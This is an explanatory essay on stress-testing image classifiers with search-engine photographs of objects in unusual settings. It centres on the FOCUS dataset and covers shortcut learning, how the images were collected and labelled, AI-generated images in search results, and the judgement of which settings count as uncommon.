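# Testing image classifiers on search-engine photographs of objects in unusual settings

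## Why standard test accuracy can mislead, and what a stress test adds

An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list and assigns a photograph the label with the highest score. The usual measure of quality is top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs on which that label matches the one people gave. The model learns to compute these scores from pixels through training, which adjusts its internal numbers until it labels a large set of example photographs correctly. It is liable to learn any regularity in those photographs that helps it do so.

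Most research on classifiers uses photographs from ImageNet. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images for 21,841 of these sets. By "ImageNet", researchers usually mean the smaller part used in an annual competition from 2010 onwards, which has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers did not release the test labels, so published accuracies are generally measured on the validation images.

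Four families of models recur in this work. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and EfficientNet, slide small learned filters across the image and combine local patterns into larger ones. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them. Image-text models, of which CLIP is the best known, learn from web images paired with their captions. They classify a photograph by phrasing each label as a caption and choosing the one that fits best. Multimodal language models, such as GPT-4o, take images and text as input and reply in words, so the evaluator must match the reply to a label.

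*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared all four on 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It scored each model against both the original labels and new ones, which accept any of several answers where a photograph contains several objects.

| Model | Family | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Vision transformer | 90.1% | 90.0% |
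| EfficientNet-L2 | Convolutional network | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Image-text model | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 76.4% | 82.4% |

The last row shows GPT-4o because technical problems with the interface to the newer GPT-5 prevented its use, so that row doesn't show how the newest systems perform. The top two models had trained on ImageNet's own labels, and their scores barely rose with better labels, while the other two models gained three and six points. A high ImageNet score therefore partly reflects how well a model fits quirks particular to ImageNet.

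### What a randomly drawn test set cannot detect

ImageNet's organisers followed standard practice: they gathered extra images for validation and testing by the same method as the training images, then split them at random. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training data. Accuracy on it is a good measure of how often the model will be right on new photographs of the same kind. It cannot show which cues the model relies on, because a cue that predicts the label in the training images predicts it equally well in the test images.

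Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More pictures from the same source could not have shown which of these rules the network was using.

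Averaging also hides failures. Suppose 2% of a test set shows objects in unusual places, and a model classifies 50% of those images correctly and 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 89.2%. The 40-point gap lowers its overall accuracy by just 0.8 points, less than half the difference between the two best models in the table above.

### How image search fills a dataset with typical scenes

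How often ImageNet shows objects in unusual places depends on how its creators found the pictures. They queried several search engines with each category's synonyms, then added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Search results were only about 10% accurate, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), so paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had to filter them. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the query had already determined each image's label, and the workers only confirmed that the object was there. The instructions encouraged them to accept pictures with clutter or partly hidden objects, but no step was designed to vary the surroundings.

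A search for a bare noun tends to return the object in the settings where people usually photograph it. *FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) starts from this observation. Ships are mostly on water, so a search for "ship" is very unlikely to return a ship on grass among its first results. Kattakinda and Feizi also ran automatic detectors of weather, time of day and location over ImageNet's training images, and found that scenes in the dark or in bad weather were severely underrepresented. The detectors agreed with human annotators only 71% to 75% of the time, so the exact shares are rough, but the finding that such scenes are underrepresented seems safe enough.

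Search engines may not be the main reason ImageNet's pictures are so stereotypical. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet from LAION, a collection of 400 million web images with captions, selecting images by caption alone. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on the new set. CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the two sets, which suggests that the new images were not simply harder, although Shirali and Hardt caution that they had used CLIP's text component to choose the captions. The new images were more varied, and in almost two-thirds of the categories they resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's do. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to ImageNet's workers, who looked at each picture before accepting it and so favoured stereotypical ones, whereas a caption contains too little information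 about a picture to allow much of that selection. In support, they found that images accepted by fewer workers looked more like the caption-only set.

If they are right, any test set built from search results could have the same bias, since people check those pictures too. A photograph of a ship on grass might have an unusual setting but still show the ship more clearly than most photographs do.

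### The background as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the object. The standard example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the first tag was "cow", with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the sea, the top tags included "mammal" but not "cow". This is probably because cows in training photographs nearly always stand on grass, so grass is good evidence of a cow and its absence is evidence against one.

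Three photographs prove very little, but the same paper also reports measurements from camera traps in the American Southwest, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. Beery and her co-authors trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at those locations on different days and on images from nine new locations. The species were the same and occurred in similar proportions. The classifier got 19% of images wrong at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Removing most of the background therefore helped at both sets of locations, but the error rate at the new ones was still more than twice as high. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

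Researchers isolate the effect of the background by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet images into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and vehicle. Models they trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds contain information about the category. To test whether models with normal ImageNet training use that information, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same category or a random one. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with the random backgrounds. Both sets contain pasted objects, so pasting artefacts should largely cancel out.

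Newer architectures have not removed the effect. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into backgrounds at graded distances from the object's usual setting and tested 35 models: convolutional networks, vision transformers and image-text models. Every model's accuracy fell as the background grew less related, by roughly 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. When six representative models were shown backgrounds with no object, they still predicted the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible labels. A minority of backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings, had the opposite effect. The steady decline also appears only when distance is based on what classifiers have learned; distances from WordNet give a differently shaped curve. Plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points, and Bersch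 and colleagues conclude from this that the object remains the main source of evidence and the background a supplement.

Multimodal language models can make a related error. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model, was shown scenes that lacked an expected object, it wrongly identified the object as present in 56% to 65% of cases. Larger models may well do better.

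Using context is not always a mistake. Kattakinda and Feizi acknowledge that people use it too, particularly when an object is half hidden. But a person who can plainly see a cow does not need to consult the grass, whereas they find that models use the context regardless. It is hard to tell from an accuracy score alone whether a model relied on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes two predictions by CLIP-type models. The first correctly identified a water ouzel but relied on the surrounding water, and the second mislabelled a jaguar as a cheetah although the model had attended to the animal. Accuracy counts the first as a success and the second as a failure, even though the first is the one that relied on the background.

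### Distribution shift and the stress test

A distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of images a model trained on and the kinds it is tested or used on. An out-of-distribution test set deliberately differs from the training data in some stated way, as with the stars and moons in new positions or the camera traps at new sites. A stress test evaluates a model under conditions in which someone suspects it will fail. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tie the term to what they call a contract, an explicit statement of how a model should behave, which the test can then falsify. An example of a contract would be "This model recognises a cow whatever it is standing on."

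Three designs for a stress test are stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations. A stratified evaluation divides a test set by some feature, such as the time of day, and compares accuracy between the parts. A shifted evaluation uses images from a deliberately different source. A contrastive evaluation changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes. Xiao and colleagues come close to this by swapping image backgrounds, but they report averages across images.

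D'Amour and his co-authors give another reason for stress tests, one that doesn't depend on all models sharing the same shortcuts. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on standard test data, since standard accuracy then gives no basis for choosing among them. They trained the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. On ordinary ImageNet images, the 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. There was little correlation between a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images and its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

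Accuracy varied less between copies on natural photographs than on pixelated images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that varies the settings and positions of everyday objects, all 50 copies scored close to 26%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Pairs of copies gave different answers on 51% of the photographs, against 25% on ImageNet images of the same categories, but some disagreement is inevitable when most answers are wrong and there are hundreds of possible wrong answers. For objects in odd places and positions, the seed seems to have affected which photographs a copy missed much more than how many. The low accuracy therefore looks like a weakness the copies share, which a stress test on a single copy would catch. On pixelated images, however, a test of one copy is a poor guide to how another will perform.

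"Distributional robustness", a common phrase in papers in this area, here means accuracy that holds up across shifts of this kind. Distributionally robust optimisation is a separate concept, a training method that minimises a model's loss on the worst of several possible distributions or groups of data instead of its average loss. Using that method is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing a given stress test. High accuracy under shift doesn't show that a model is robust in a stricter sense, because a model that is better at everything will score higher on shifted data too. The stricter sense is called effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what the standard score predicts.

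The running example is FOCUS (Familiar Objects in Common and Uncommon Settings), a dataset that Kattakinda and Feizi presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. It contains about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of object (trucks, cars, planes, ships, cats, dogs, horses, deer, frogs and birds), which they found by adding a setting to the search query, as in "bird indoors". Each photograph is labeled with time of day, weather and location. In the terms of D'Amour and his co-authors, FOCUS is a shifted evaluation, because its images come from a different collection than ImageNet's. It is also stratified, because the labels allow a comparison of common settings with uncommon ones. Kattakinda and Feizi tested eight classifiers, including ResNet50, two EfficientNets, a vision transformer and CLIP, and all were less accurate in the uncommon settings. They had driving in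 mind, where a system that handles pedestrians on a sunny day may also encounter a car buried in snow.

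## Collecting images of objects in chosen settings from a search engine

To find photographs of a ship on grass, one has to search for that combination explicitly. Search engines handle such queries well enough for the method to work. Kattakinda and Feizi found that even "bird indoors" returned a few relevant pictures. The main alternative, used for ObjectNet, is to have people take photographs to order, but this limits the test to objects a person can easily pick up and move, while a search engine can supply deer and ships as readily as chairs.

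### Choosing the objects and writing the queries

Kattakinda and Feizi took the ten object categories in FOCUS from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of very small images. The categories are broad (every breed of dog counts as "dog") and together cover 226 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so FOCUS can be used to test any classifier trained on ImageNet.

Kattakinda and Feizi then searched for images through Microsoft's Bing Image Search API, which lets a program submit searches and collect the results. Each query joined an object to a setting with a preposition. The general phrases were "in rain", "in fog", "on snow", "in a desert", "on sand", "in forest", "on water", "at night", "on grass", "on a street" and "on a road". Twelve further queries applied to particular objects, among them "ship on ice", "cat on a couch", "horse in a stable" and "plane in a hangar". With the 11 general phrases applied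 to each of the ten objects, this made 122 basic queries. They added more queries using synonyms for the objects and settings, since a picture captioned "boat" might not come up under "ship". They requested only images licensed for sharing so that they could publish them. They collected about 37,000 images, or roughly 300 for each basic query.

The choice of search phrases has a large effect on what ends up in the dataset. The published list has no general phrase for "indoors", only object-specific ones about couches, beds, floors, stables, garages and hangars. FOCUS has 1,344 cats and 790 dogs indoors, but only 40 birds, 39 frogs, 10 deer and 5 ships. Ships are rarer indoors than cats, but some of the difference may be because the list has no indoor query for the last four. The list also has no phrase for falling snow, and FOCUS has only three ships and no frogs in that setting.

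He, Shen and Cui (2019), in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, chose the settings for their dataset, NICO, from tags on existing photographs. For each of 19 kinds of animal and vehicle, they looked up the tags that most often accompany it in YFCC100M, a public collection of pictures from Flickr. They dropped tags that went with only a few objects and sorted the rest by hand, keeping those that described a background ("on snow") or an attribute such as colour or action ("white bear", "climbing monkey"). They paired each object with each of its remaining tags, searched for the pairs on both Google and Bing, and took the top-ranked images as candidates. NICO has 188 of these pairs and nearly 25,000 images.

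Starting from tags makes it likely that enough pictures exist, and NICO's contexts are fairly even in size, averaging between 83 and 215 images depending on the object. But a tag makes the list only if it often occurs with the object, which rules out most very unusual scenes, probably including a boat on grass. FOCUS pairs every object with every general phrase, whether or not anyone has photographed the combination. It therefore includes stranger scenes, but the number of images per combination is very uneven, with 1,255 of deer on grass and 7 of frogs on snow.

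*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes NICO's successor, which combines the two approaches on a much larger scale. It has 80 categories of object, and each category has ten settings shared with all the others and ten of its own. A single phrase finds only some of the relevant pictures, so the researchers broke each shared setting down into concrete situations. "Water", for instance, includes swimming, in a pool and in a river. They searched for over 32,000 combinations of words, about twenty for each of the 1,600 pairs of object and setting.

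For *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) searched Flickr and Google for 36 categories of object, adding words for countries, places, materials, periods ("80s") and odd appearances ("odd helmet"). He also took drawings, clip art and clay models from the themed panels in the search results, and added pictures from image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The set has 8,060 images, and Borji deliberately favoured strange ones. D2O is therefore a broad test of recognition but poorly suited to studying settings, because a classifier that fails on a clay elephant may not have been misled by its surroundings. Every image has a one-pixel green border to make copies easier to spot if they leak into other datasets, and testers remove it just before use.

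### Removing the wrong results

Many of the images that a search engine returns do not match the query. Kattakinda and Feizi report that a significant fraction of theirs lacked the object or showed it in the wrong setting. They therefore paid people to check every image, and kept about 21,000 of the 37,000. The groups into which they divide the dataset for scoring add up to 20,813 images, or 56% of those collected. (The total printed with those groups is 23,902, which appears to be an error.) Zhang and colleagues kept 232,400 of over 1.0 million images, or at most 23%.

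The two teams had different rules for keeping a picture, so these figures don't show that Bing worked better for FOCUS than the engines did for NICO++. FOCUS's workers labelled the location, weather and time of day afresh, so if a search for dogs on grass returned a dog on sand, the picture could stay in the dataset as a dog on sand. FOCUS has 1,139 images labelled "rocks", a setting that appears in none of the listed phrases. In NICO++, two annotators had to agree on each image. That requirement alone probably accounts for only a little of the difference. If each annotator independently passed 90% of the good pictures, the pair would still pass 81%. Overlap between searches may matter more. Twenty wordings of the same setting will often return the same photograph, which belongs in the dataset only once, and if the million downloads include such repeats, they lower the yield.

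For a stress test, the number of downloads that end up as photographs of an object in an uncommon setting matters more. By Kattakinda and Feizi's own classification, FOCUS has 6,669 such photographs, 18% of what they downloaded. Some of their queries, such as "ship on water", were for common settings, so 18% understates the yield of the queries for uncommon ones, but it gives an idea of the work involved.

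Bad weather was the hardest setting to find. The researchers tried eleven phrases with every object, including "in rain", but only 182 photographs in FOCUS show rain, less than 1% of the total. Of these, 92 show cars, three show frogs and two show deer. Rain is hard to see in a still photograph, so the workers may have missed some of it. People probably also take fewer photographs when it rains. Two photographs are too few to measure a classifier's accuracy on deer in rain.

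*Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild* (2023) tested classifiers on Google Images results without removing any of them. It used the names of different kinds of cat as queries and took about 50 results for each name. ResNet50 scored 92% on "persian cat" and 90% on "siamese cat", but 24% on "egyptian cat" and 12% on "angora cat".

The low scores are very hard to interpret. Some of the pictures for "egyptian cat" were drawings or photographs of souvenirs, and several classifiers labelled them "comic book", which is not clearly wrong for a drawing. For "angora cat", ResNet50 had no correct label available, because the only Angora among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is a rabbit (Borji's list of matching categories puts it under "rabbit"). Its most frequent wrong label, "persian cat", was about the best available, and the 12% counted as correct may well be cats that it classified as rabbits.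 Several well-known networks, including DenseNet and Xception, scored zero in every category. Since ResNet50 recognised nine in ten Siamese cats, it seems more likely that the experimenters fed images to those networks incorrectly than that the networks could not recognise cats at all. A low score could therefore be due to the classifier, the search engine, the query or the test software, and a person has to check the pictures to find out which.

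### What a search engine favours

Human checking can remove pictures that don't match the label, but it can't add pictures that the engine never returned. Kattakinda and Feizi explain that ordinary datasets are full of typical scenes because, "barring any bias in the search engine", it is reasonable to expect the images to represent the real world accurately. But search engines are designed to satisfy the person searching, and there are several reasons to expect their results to differ from a fair sample of the world.

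A search engine can only find photographs that someone has taken and put online, and people photograph holidays, pets and striking sights much more than a parked van in drizzle. Image search also relies heavily on text, such as captions, file names and the words around a picture on its web page. A search for a ship on grass will most reliably find a photograph if someone wrote about the grass, and people tend to mention a setting when it is the point of the picture. Photographs in which the unusual setting is incidental are harder to find, although a classifier in use would have to classify many of them.

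Search engines also rank their results with learned models that use signals such as which pictures people click on. This presumably favours sharp, well-composed images with the object in full view. The effect could be worse for a stress test if the engine also compares the picture's content with the query. A photograph in which the engine's own model fails to recognise the ship may then never reach the first pages of results, even though the test is meant to contain such photographs.

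A query like "dog on a couch" can also bring up staged professional photographs with studio lighting. FOCUS's licence filter probably excluded most commercial stock photography, though free stock sites use permissive licences too. Search results can also contain near-duplicates, because websites copy, crop and resize one another's pictures, and many people photograph the same famous object. If thirty of FOCUS's 105 photographs of ships on grass showed one museum ship, the score would depend much more on that ship than a reader would expect from a set of that size.

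Search-built datasets need not be as tidy as ImageNet. He and colleagues deliberately did not filter for centred objects, and they describe NICO's images as rich in context and often taken from unusual angles. They trained a small network on 8,000 of the animal pictures, and it classified only 49.6% of new pictures correctly, even though these were drawn at random from the same contexts. They attribute the low score to the variety of the images. However, 8,000 images is very few for training a network from scratch, so the score would have been low anyway, and I would not rely on it as evidence of that variety.

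FOCUS's own counts are a better test of the assumption, and they make it hard to accept. Most frogs are active at night, and many come out in the rain. Kattakinda and Feizi searched for frogs in both conditions, yet their dataset has 931 frogs in daylight, 180 at night and 3 in rain. The counts seem to depend more on when people take photographs than on when frogs are active. The camera traps that Beery and her co-authors used avoid this bias, but they cover only a few places and species.

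The FOCUS paper uses the assumption only to explain why typical scenes dominate, and for that it need only be roughly right. The assumption matters more when someone treats rarity in search results as rarity in the world, or a score on such pictures as the accuracy to expect in use. Even comparing accuracy between common and uncommon settings can mislead. Someone who photographs a ship in a field probably does so because of the ship, which then fills the frame, whereas a ship at sea may be a speck on the horizon. That would make the uncommon pictures easier to classify and the gap in accuracy too small. Pictures taken in fog or at night would make the gap too large, because the object is harder to see whatever its surroundings.

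### Whether researchers can still collect images this way

Microsoft has retired the Bing Search APIs, the interface behind FOCUS. It gave notice that it would shut down existing access completely on 11 August 2025, and its developer documentation now confirms the retirement. Customers had about 90 days' warning, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The replacement that Microsoft recommends, Grounding with Bing Search, supplies current web information to a language model while it writes an answer, so it does not help with collecting a large set of images. Microsoft's *SharePoint Pages* (2026) announced that people building pages in SharePoint would also no longer be able to search the web for images. Windows Report's *Microsoft will retire Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2026*, whose headline has the wrong year, adds that DuckDuckGo and other large customers would keep their access.

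Google's equivalent, the Custom Search JSON API, returns web or image results to a program. According to Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page, it is closed to new customers and ends for existing ones on 1 January 2027. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* lists two alternatives, a search restricted to 50 chosen domains or an application form for access to the whole index. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* notes that there are no public prices for full access. Parallel (2026), which sells a competing product, reports that Google documented a new full-web interface in September 2026, but only for partners.

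The old service charged $5 per 1,000 requests and allowed up to 10,000 a day, so one request for each of NICO++'s 32,000 combinations would have cost about $160 and taken four days. Requesting several pages of results per query would have multiplied the cost and time, but it would still have been feasible for a student project.

Other search companies remain, including Brave, whose *Alternatives to the Google Search API* is partly an advertisement for itself. Another engine would have a different index and ranking, so its results would not be directly comparable with those from Bing. Searching by hand in a browser is tedious but feasible for FOCUS's 122 basic queries, but not for 32,000.

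It has become difficult to draw a fresh sample by the same rules, which would be the natural way to check whether a result holds on pictures that no model has seen. No one could ever have reproduced the collection exactly, because search indexes and rankings change constantly. Researchers can still run tests on the pictures already collected and released, which is why FOCUS's licence filter has turned out to be valuable.

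Open collections of captioned images are the most obvious substitute. Someone could search the captions in LAION for "ship" and "grass", much as Shirali and Hardt searched them for ImageNet's categories. The selection rule would be public, with no hidden ranking, and others could apply it to the same list. The search would still depend on text, and because LAION distributes links to images, some of the pictures disappear as websites change. LAION's makers also used CLIP to discard pairs in which the caption and picture seemed not to match, so images that CLIP fails to recognize are less likely to be included. Searching by CLIP's similarity scores instead of words would strengthen that bias and inflate CLIP's results in any comparison. Many image-text models have also been trained on collections of this kind, so the test pictures may already be in their training data.

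### AI-generated pictures among the results

An image search today may return generated images as well as photographs, a problem the makers of FOCUS did not face in 2022. *Dealing with Synthetic Data Contamination in Online Continual Learning* warned in 2024 that generated images would make it hard to gather clean datasets from the internet, and it found severe losses of accuracy in certain models trained on contaminated data. In a test set, generated images raise a different concern. A generated ship on grass shows what an image generator produces for those words, so a classifier's score on it may not carry over to real ships.

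Few studies have measured how common AI-generated pictures are in search results. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that AI-generated material made up about 25% of the top 30 search results on TikTok and 5% on Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. Over 80% of this material looked photorealistic. Dataset builders would not search those platforms, however, and the evidence for Google Images is anecdotal. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024) collected complaints from artists who could no longer find reliable reference pictures, and described an AI-generated selfie of Tiananmen Square's "Tank Man" that had reached the top of Google's results.

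Generated images probably affect searches for uncommon settings the most. Suppose that the web holds a million photographs of ships on water and a hundred of ships on grass, and that people generate fifty pictures of each. Generated pictures would then make up a third of the images of ships on grass, but a negligible share of those on water. People also like to ask image generators for odd combinations.

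Human checkers would catch only some of the generated images. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) correctly identified 76% of generated images and 74% of photographs. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used deliberately difficult examples, and its 165 participants averaged 54%, barely better than guessing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 search results are generated. At the first study's rates, checkers would keep 48 generated images and 592 photographs, so 7.5% of the final set would be generated, and they would discard 208 photographs. If Pavão's 54% applied equally to both kinds of image, the generated share would be nearly 18%, only slightly below the original 20%.

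Software does not reliably identify AI-generated images either. In *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images*, Karageorgiou, Bammey and colleagues (2024) collected different online copies of the same generated images. They found that detectors missed many of them, and that most detectors did worse the longer an image had been in circulation. DuckDuckGo's setting for hiding AI-generated images may reduce their number in search results.

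A surer remedy is to use only pictures from before image generators became widely available. Pavão took his real photographs from CC12M, a 2021 collection of captioned web images, and the Flickr pictures in YFCC100M are older still. But old, public photographs are the ones today's models are most likely to have trained on.

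## Labelling location, weather and time of day, and deciding what is uncommon

Kattakinda and Feizi used search queries only to find photographs, and had people label what each one showed, because a query is a poor label for its results. "Car in rain" specifies an object and a kind of weather, but not the time of day or the location. The results could include a taxi on a city street at midnight, a jeep in a forest at noon, and a wet windscreen with no car in view. If a classifier failed on these photographs, nobody could tell from the query alone whether the rain, the darkness or the trees had caused the failure.

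### The label scheme

Each photograph in FOCUS has one label for time of day (day or night), one for weather (such as sunny, foggy, raining or snowing) and a set of labels for location. The locations are forest, grass, indoors, rocks, sand, snow, street and water. Workers could also answer "none", for instance when labelling the weather in a photograph of a cat on a couch.

In this scheme, snow counts as weather when it is falling and as a location when it is on the ground. A photograph of a car buried in snow under a blue sky therefore has sunny weather and a snowy location. The distinction is useful because falling snow hides part of the object, while snow on the ground mainly replaces the usual background.

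The location label is a set because many photographs show several kinds of surroundings, such as a beach with the sea behind it. But the set doesn't identify which surface the object is on. If workers tick everything in view, a ship stranded on a river bank gets "grass" and "water", and so does a ship afloat near a grassy shore. The test needs pictures like the first, but no rule based on these labels can separate them from ordinary ones like the second.

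The other two labels lose some detail too. Dusk has to count as day, night or none. "None" can mean that a photograph shows no weather or that a worker couldn't tell what the weather was, as in a close-up of a frog. The list of locations doesn't include the sky, so a plane in flight presumably gets "none" for location, even though the sky is where people most often see planes.

### How workers assigned the labels

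Workers who passed a qualification test received batches of 25 images, including two whose labels Kattakinda and Feizi already knew. Two workers labelled each image, and the researchers kept the labels from the worker who had done better on the known images. With 23 new images per batch, the 37,000 downloaded images would have needed about 1,600 batches.

The two known images should catch people who click at random, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two workers who are both trying. Suppose one worker labels 90% of images correctly, the other labels 60% correctly, and the researchers compare them on a single batch. The better worker scores higher on the known images about 55% of the time, the worse worker scores higher about 7% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 38%. If a coin toss settles ties, the researchers pick the better worker 74% of the time, and the labels they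 keep are 82% correct on average. The labels would be 75% correct if they chose a worker at random, and 90% correct if they always chose the better one. Comparing workers over many batches would work better because each worker would have a longer record.

This procedure also makes little use of the second set of labels. When two workers disagree about a photograph, at least one is wrong or the photograph is ambiguous, and either is a reason to recheck or drop it. Keeping only the images on which both workers agree, as NICO++ did, would discard nearly a fifth of the collection but reduce the error rate from 10% to about 1%, if each worker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because people tend to make the same mistakes on difficult pictures.

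Labelling errors distort results most in rare settings. If workers wrongly chose rain for 0.2% of the dry photographs, about 41 of the 182 photographs labelled as rain, or nearly a quarter, would actually be dry. Mislabelling the same number of rain photographs as dry would make no visible difference to the thousands of dry ones. Classifiers do better on ordinary photographs, so the mislabelled dry ones would make performance in rain look better than it is.

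### Two meanings of "uncommon"

Kattakinda and Feizi next decided which times of day, weather conditions and locations were uncommon for each object. They counted a pairing as uncommon if it was rare in the world, such as a ship on grass, or rare in the ImageNet benchmark, regardless of how common it was in the world. Their example of the second kind is a plane on water, because seaplanes exist but ImageNet contains few pictures of them.

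How rare a pairing of object and setting is in the world affects how often a failure will occur in use and whether anyone could reasonably have collected training examples. Testing whether a model trained on ImageNet can recognise an object without its usual surroundings depends instead on how rare the pairing is in ImageNet. A pairing that is rare there may still be common in the hundreds of millions of web pictures used to train an image-text model, so a photograph that is a stress test for one model can be routine for another.

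The counts and the order of locations in the paper's charts imply the following division between common and uncommon locations. Any location not listed for an object counts as uncommon for it.

| Object | Common locations |
|---|---|
| Truck, car | Forest, grass, sand, street |
| Plane | Grass, street |
| Ship | Water |
| Cat | Grass, indoors, street |
| Dog | Grass, indoors, sand, street, water |
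| Horse | Forest, grass, sand |
| Deer | Forest, grass |
| Frog, bird | Forest, grass, rocks, sand, water |

Of the 80 pairings of object and location, 34 are labelled common and 46 uncommon. Many of the 46 are clearly rare, such as a deer indoors or a frog on snow. Others are harder to accept as rare. A dog in a forest is labelled uncommon, while a car in a forest is labelled common. Horses indoors are labelled uncommon, although many horses spend every night in a stable. Snow is labelled uncommon for all ten objects, including deer and trucks, which are familiar sights on snow in places with cold winters.

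Time of day has the same problem. The counts imply that night is uncommon for every object except frogs, but cars and trucks are on the road every night. These pairings can only qualify on the second ground, which makes them claims about ImageNet. The natural check would be to count how many of ImageNet's dogs are in forests and how many of its trucks are on snow.

Dark scenes and bad weather are scarce in ImageNet's training images, which supports treating night and rain as uncommon in general. For individual pairings of object and setting, the evidence is weaker and somewhat circular, because Kattakinda and Feizi judged rarity partly from the number of photographs in FOCUS itself, which depends on what they searched for. "Indoors" counts as common for cats and dogs, which had their own indoor queries, and uncommon for birds and frogs, which seem to have had none. A query for "bird in a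 cage" might well have produced several hundred indoor birds.

Having its own query did not by itself make a setting common. "Horse in a stable" and "plane in a hangar" were both queries, but "indoors" is still classed as uncommon for horses and planes. The researchers probably combined the counts with their own sense of what is normal. That is a sensible way to start, but someone else using the same two criteria could easily classify some settings differently.

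The choice of which settings count as uncommon affects the generalisation gap, the difference in accuracy between common and uncommon settings. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of ordinary photographs right and 60% of unusual ones. If a quarter of the photographs in the uncommon group are actually ordinary, its accuracy on that group will be 65%, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to 15. If 5% of the common group is also mislabelled, accuracy there will drop to 79% and the gap to 14. So these mistakes make a classifier look less dependent on familiar settings than it is, as long as they are unrelated to how hard the pictures are for other reasons. A gap measured despite such mistakes is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

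A different approach is to judge each photograph separately. *ImageNet X Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations* (2023) describes human annotations for all of ImageNet's validation images and a random 12,000 of its training images. Annotators saw each image next to a group of prototypical images and selected the factors that applied to it, such as pose, size, colour, lighting, or something blocking the object. With this method, nobody has to decide in advance whether dogs in forests are unusual, because the annotator compares each dog with typical dogs. The method also picks up oddities unrelated to location or weather, such as a strange pose, which FOCUS would miss in a picture of a dog on a lawn. But it can only measure how far a picture departs from a few prototypes, not how rare such pictures are in the world. It also covers only photographs already in ImageNet,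 so it doesn't add pictures of settings that ImageNet lacks, such as ships on grass.

### A statistical check with Gram matrices

Kattakinda and Feizi checked whether a network's behaviour supported their division. They used a method from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019). The method flags an image as unusual when the network's internal activity doesn't fit the label it predicted.

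Each layer of a convolutional network has many filters, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs in the image. A Gram matrix summarises which filters in a layer respond together. Its entry for two filters is the product of their responses at each position, summed over all positions. If filter A responds 1, 2 and 0 at three positions and filter B responds 3, 1 and 0, the entry for the pair is 1×3 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 5. Because of the summing, the matrix retains the combination of textures and patterns in an image but does not record where they were.

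If the rows of a matrix F hold the filters' responses at one layer, then the Gram matrix is F times its own transpose. The method also uses "higher-order" versions, which raise every response to a power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of each result:

$$G^{p} = \left(F^{p}\,(F^{p})^{T}\right)^{1/p}$$

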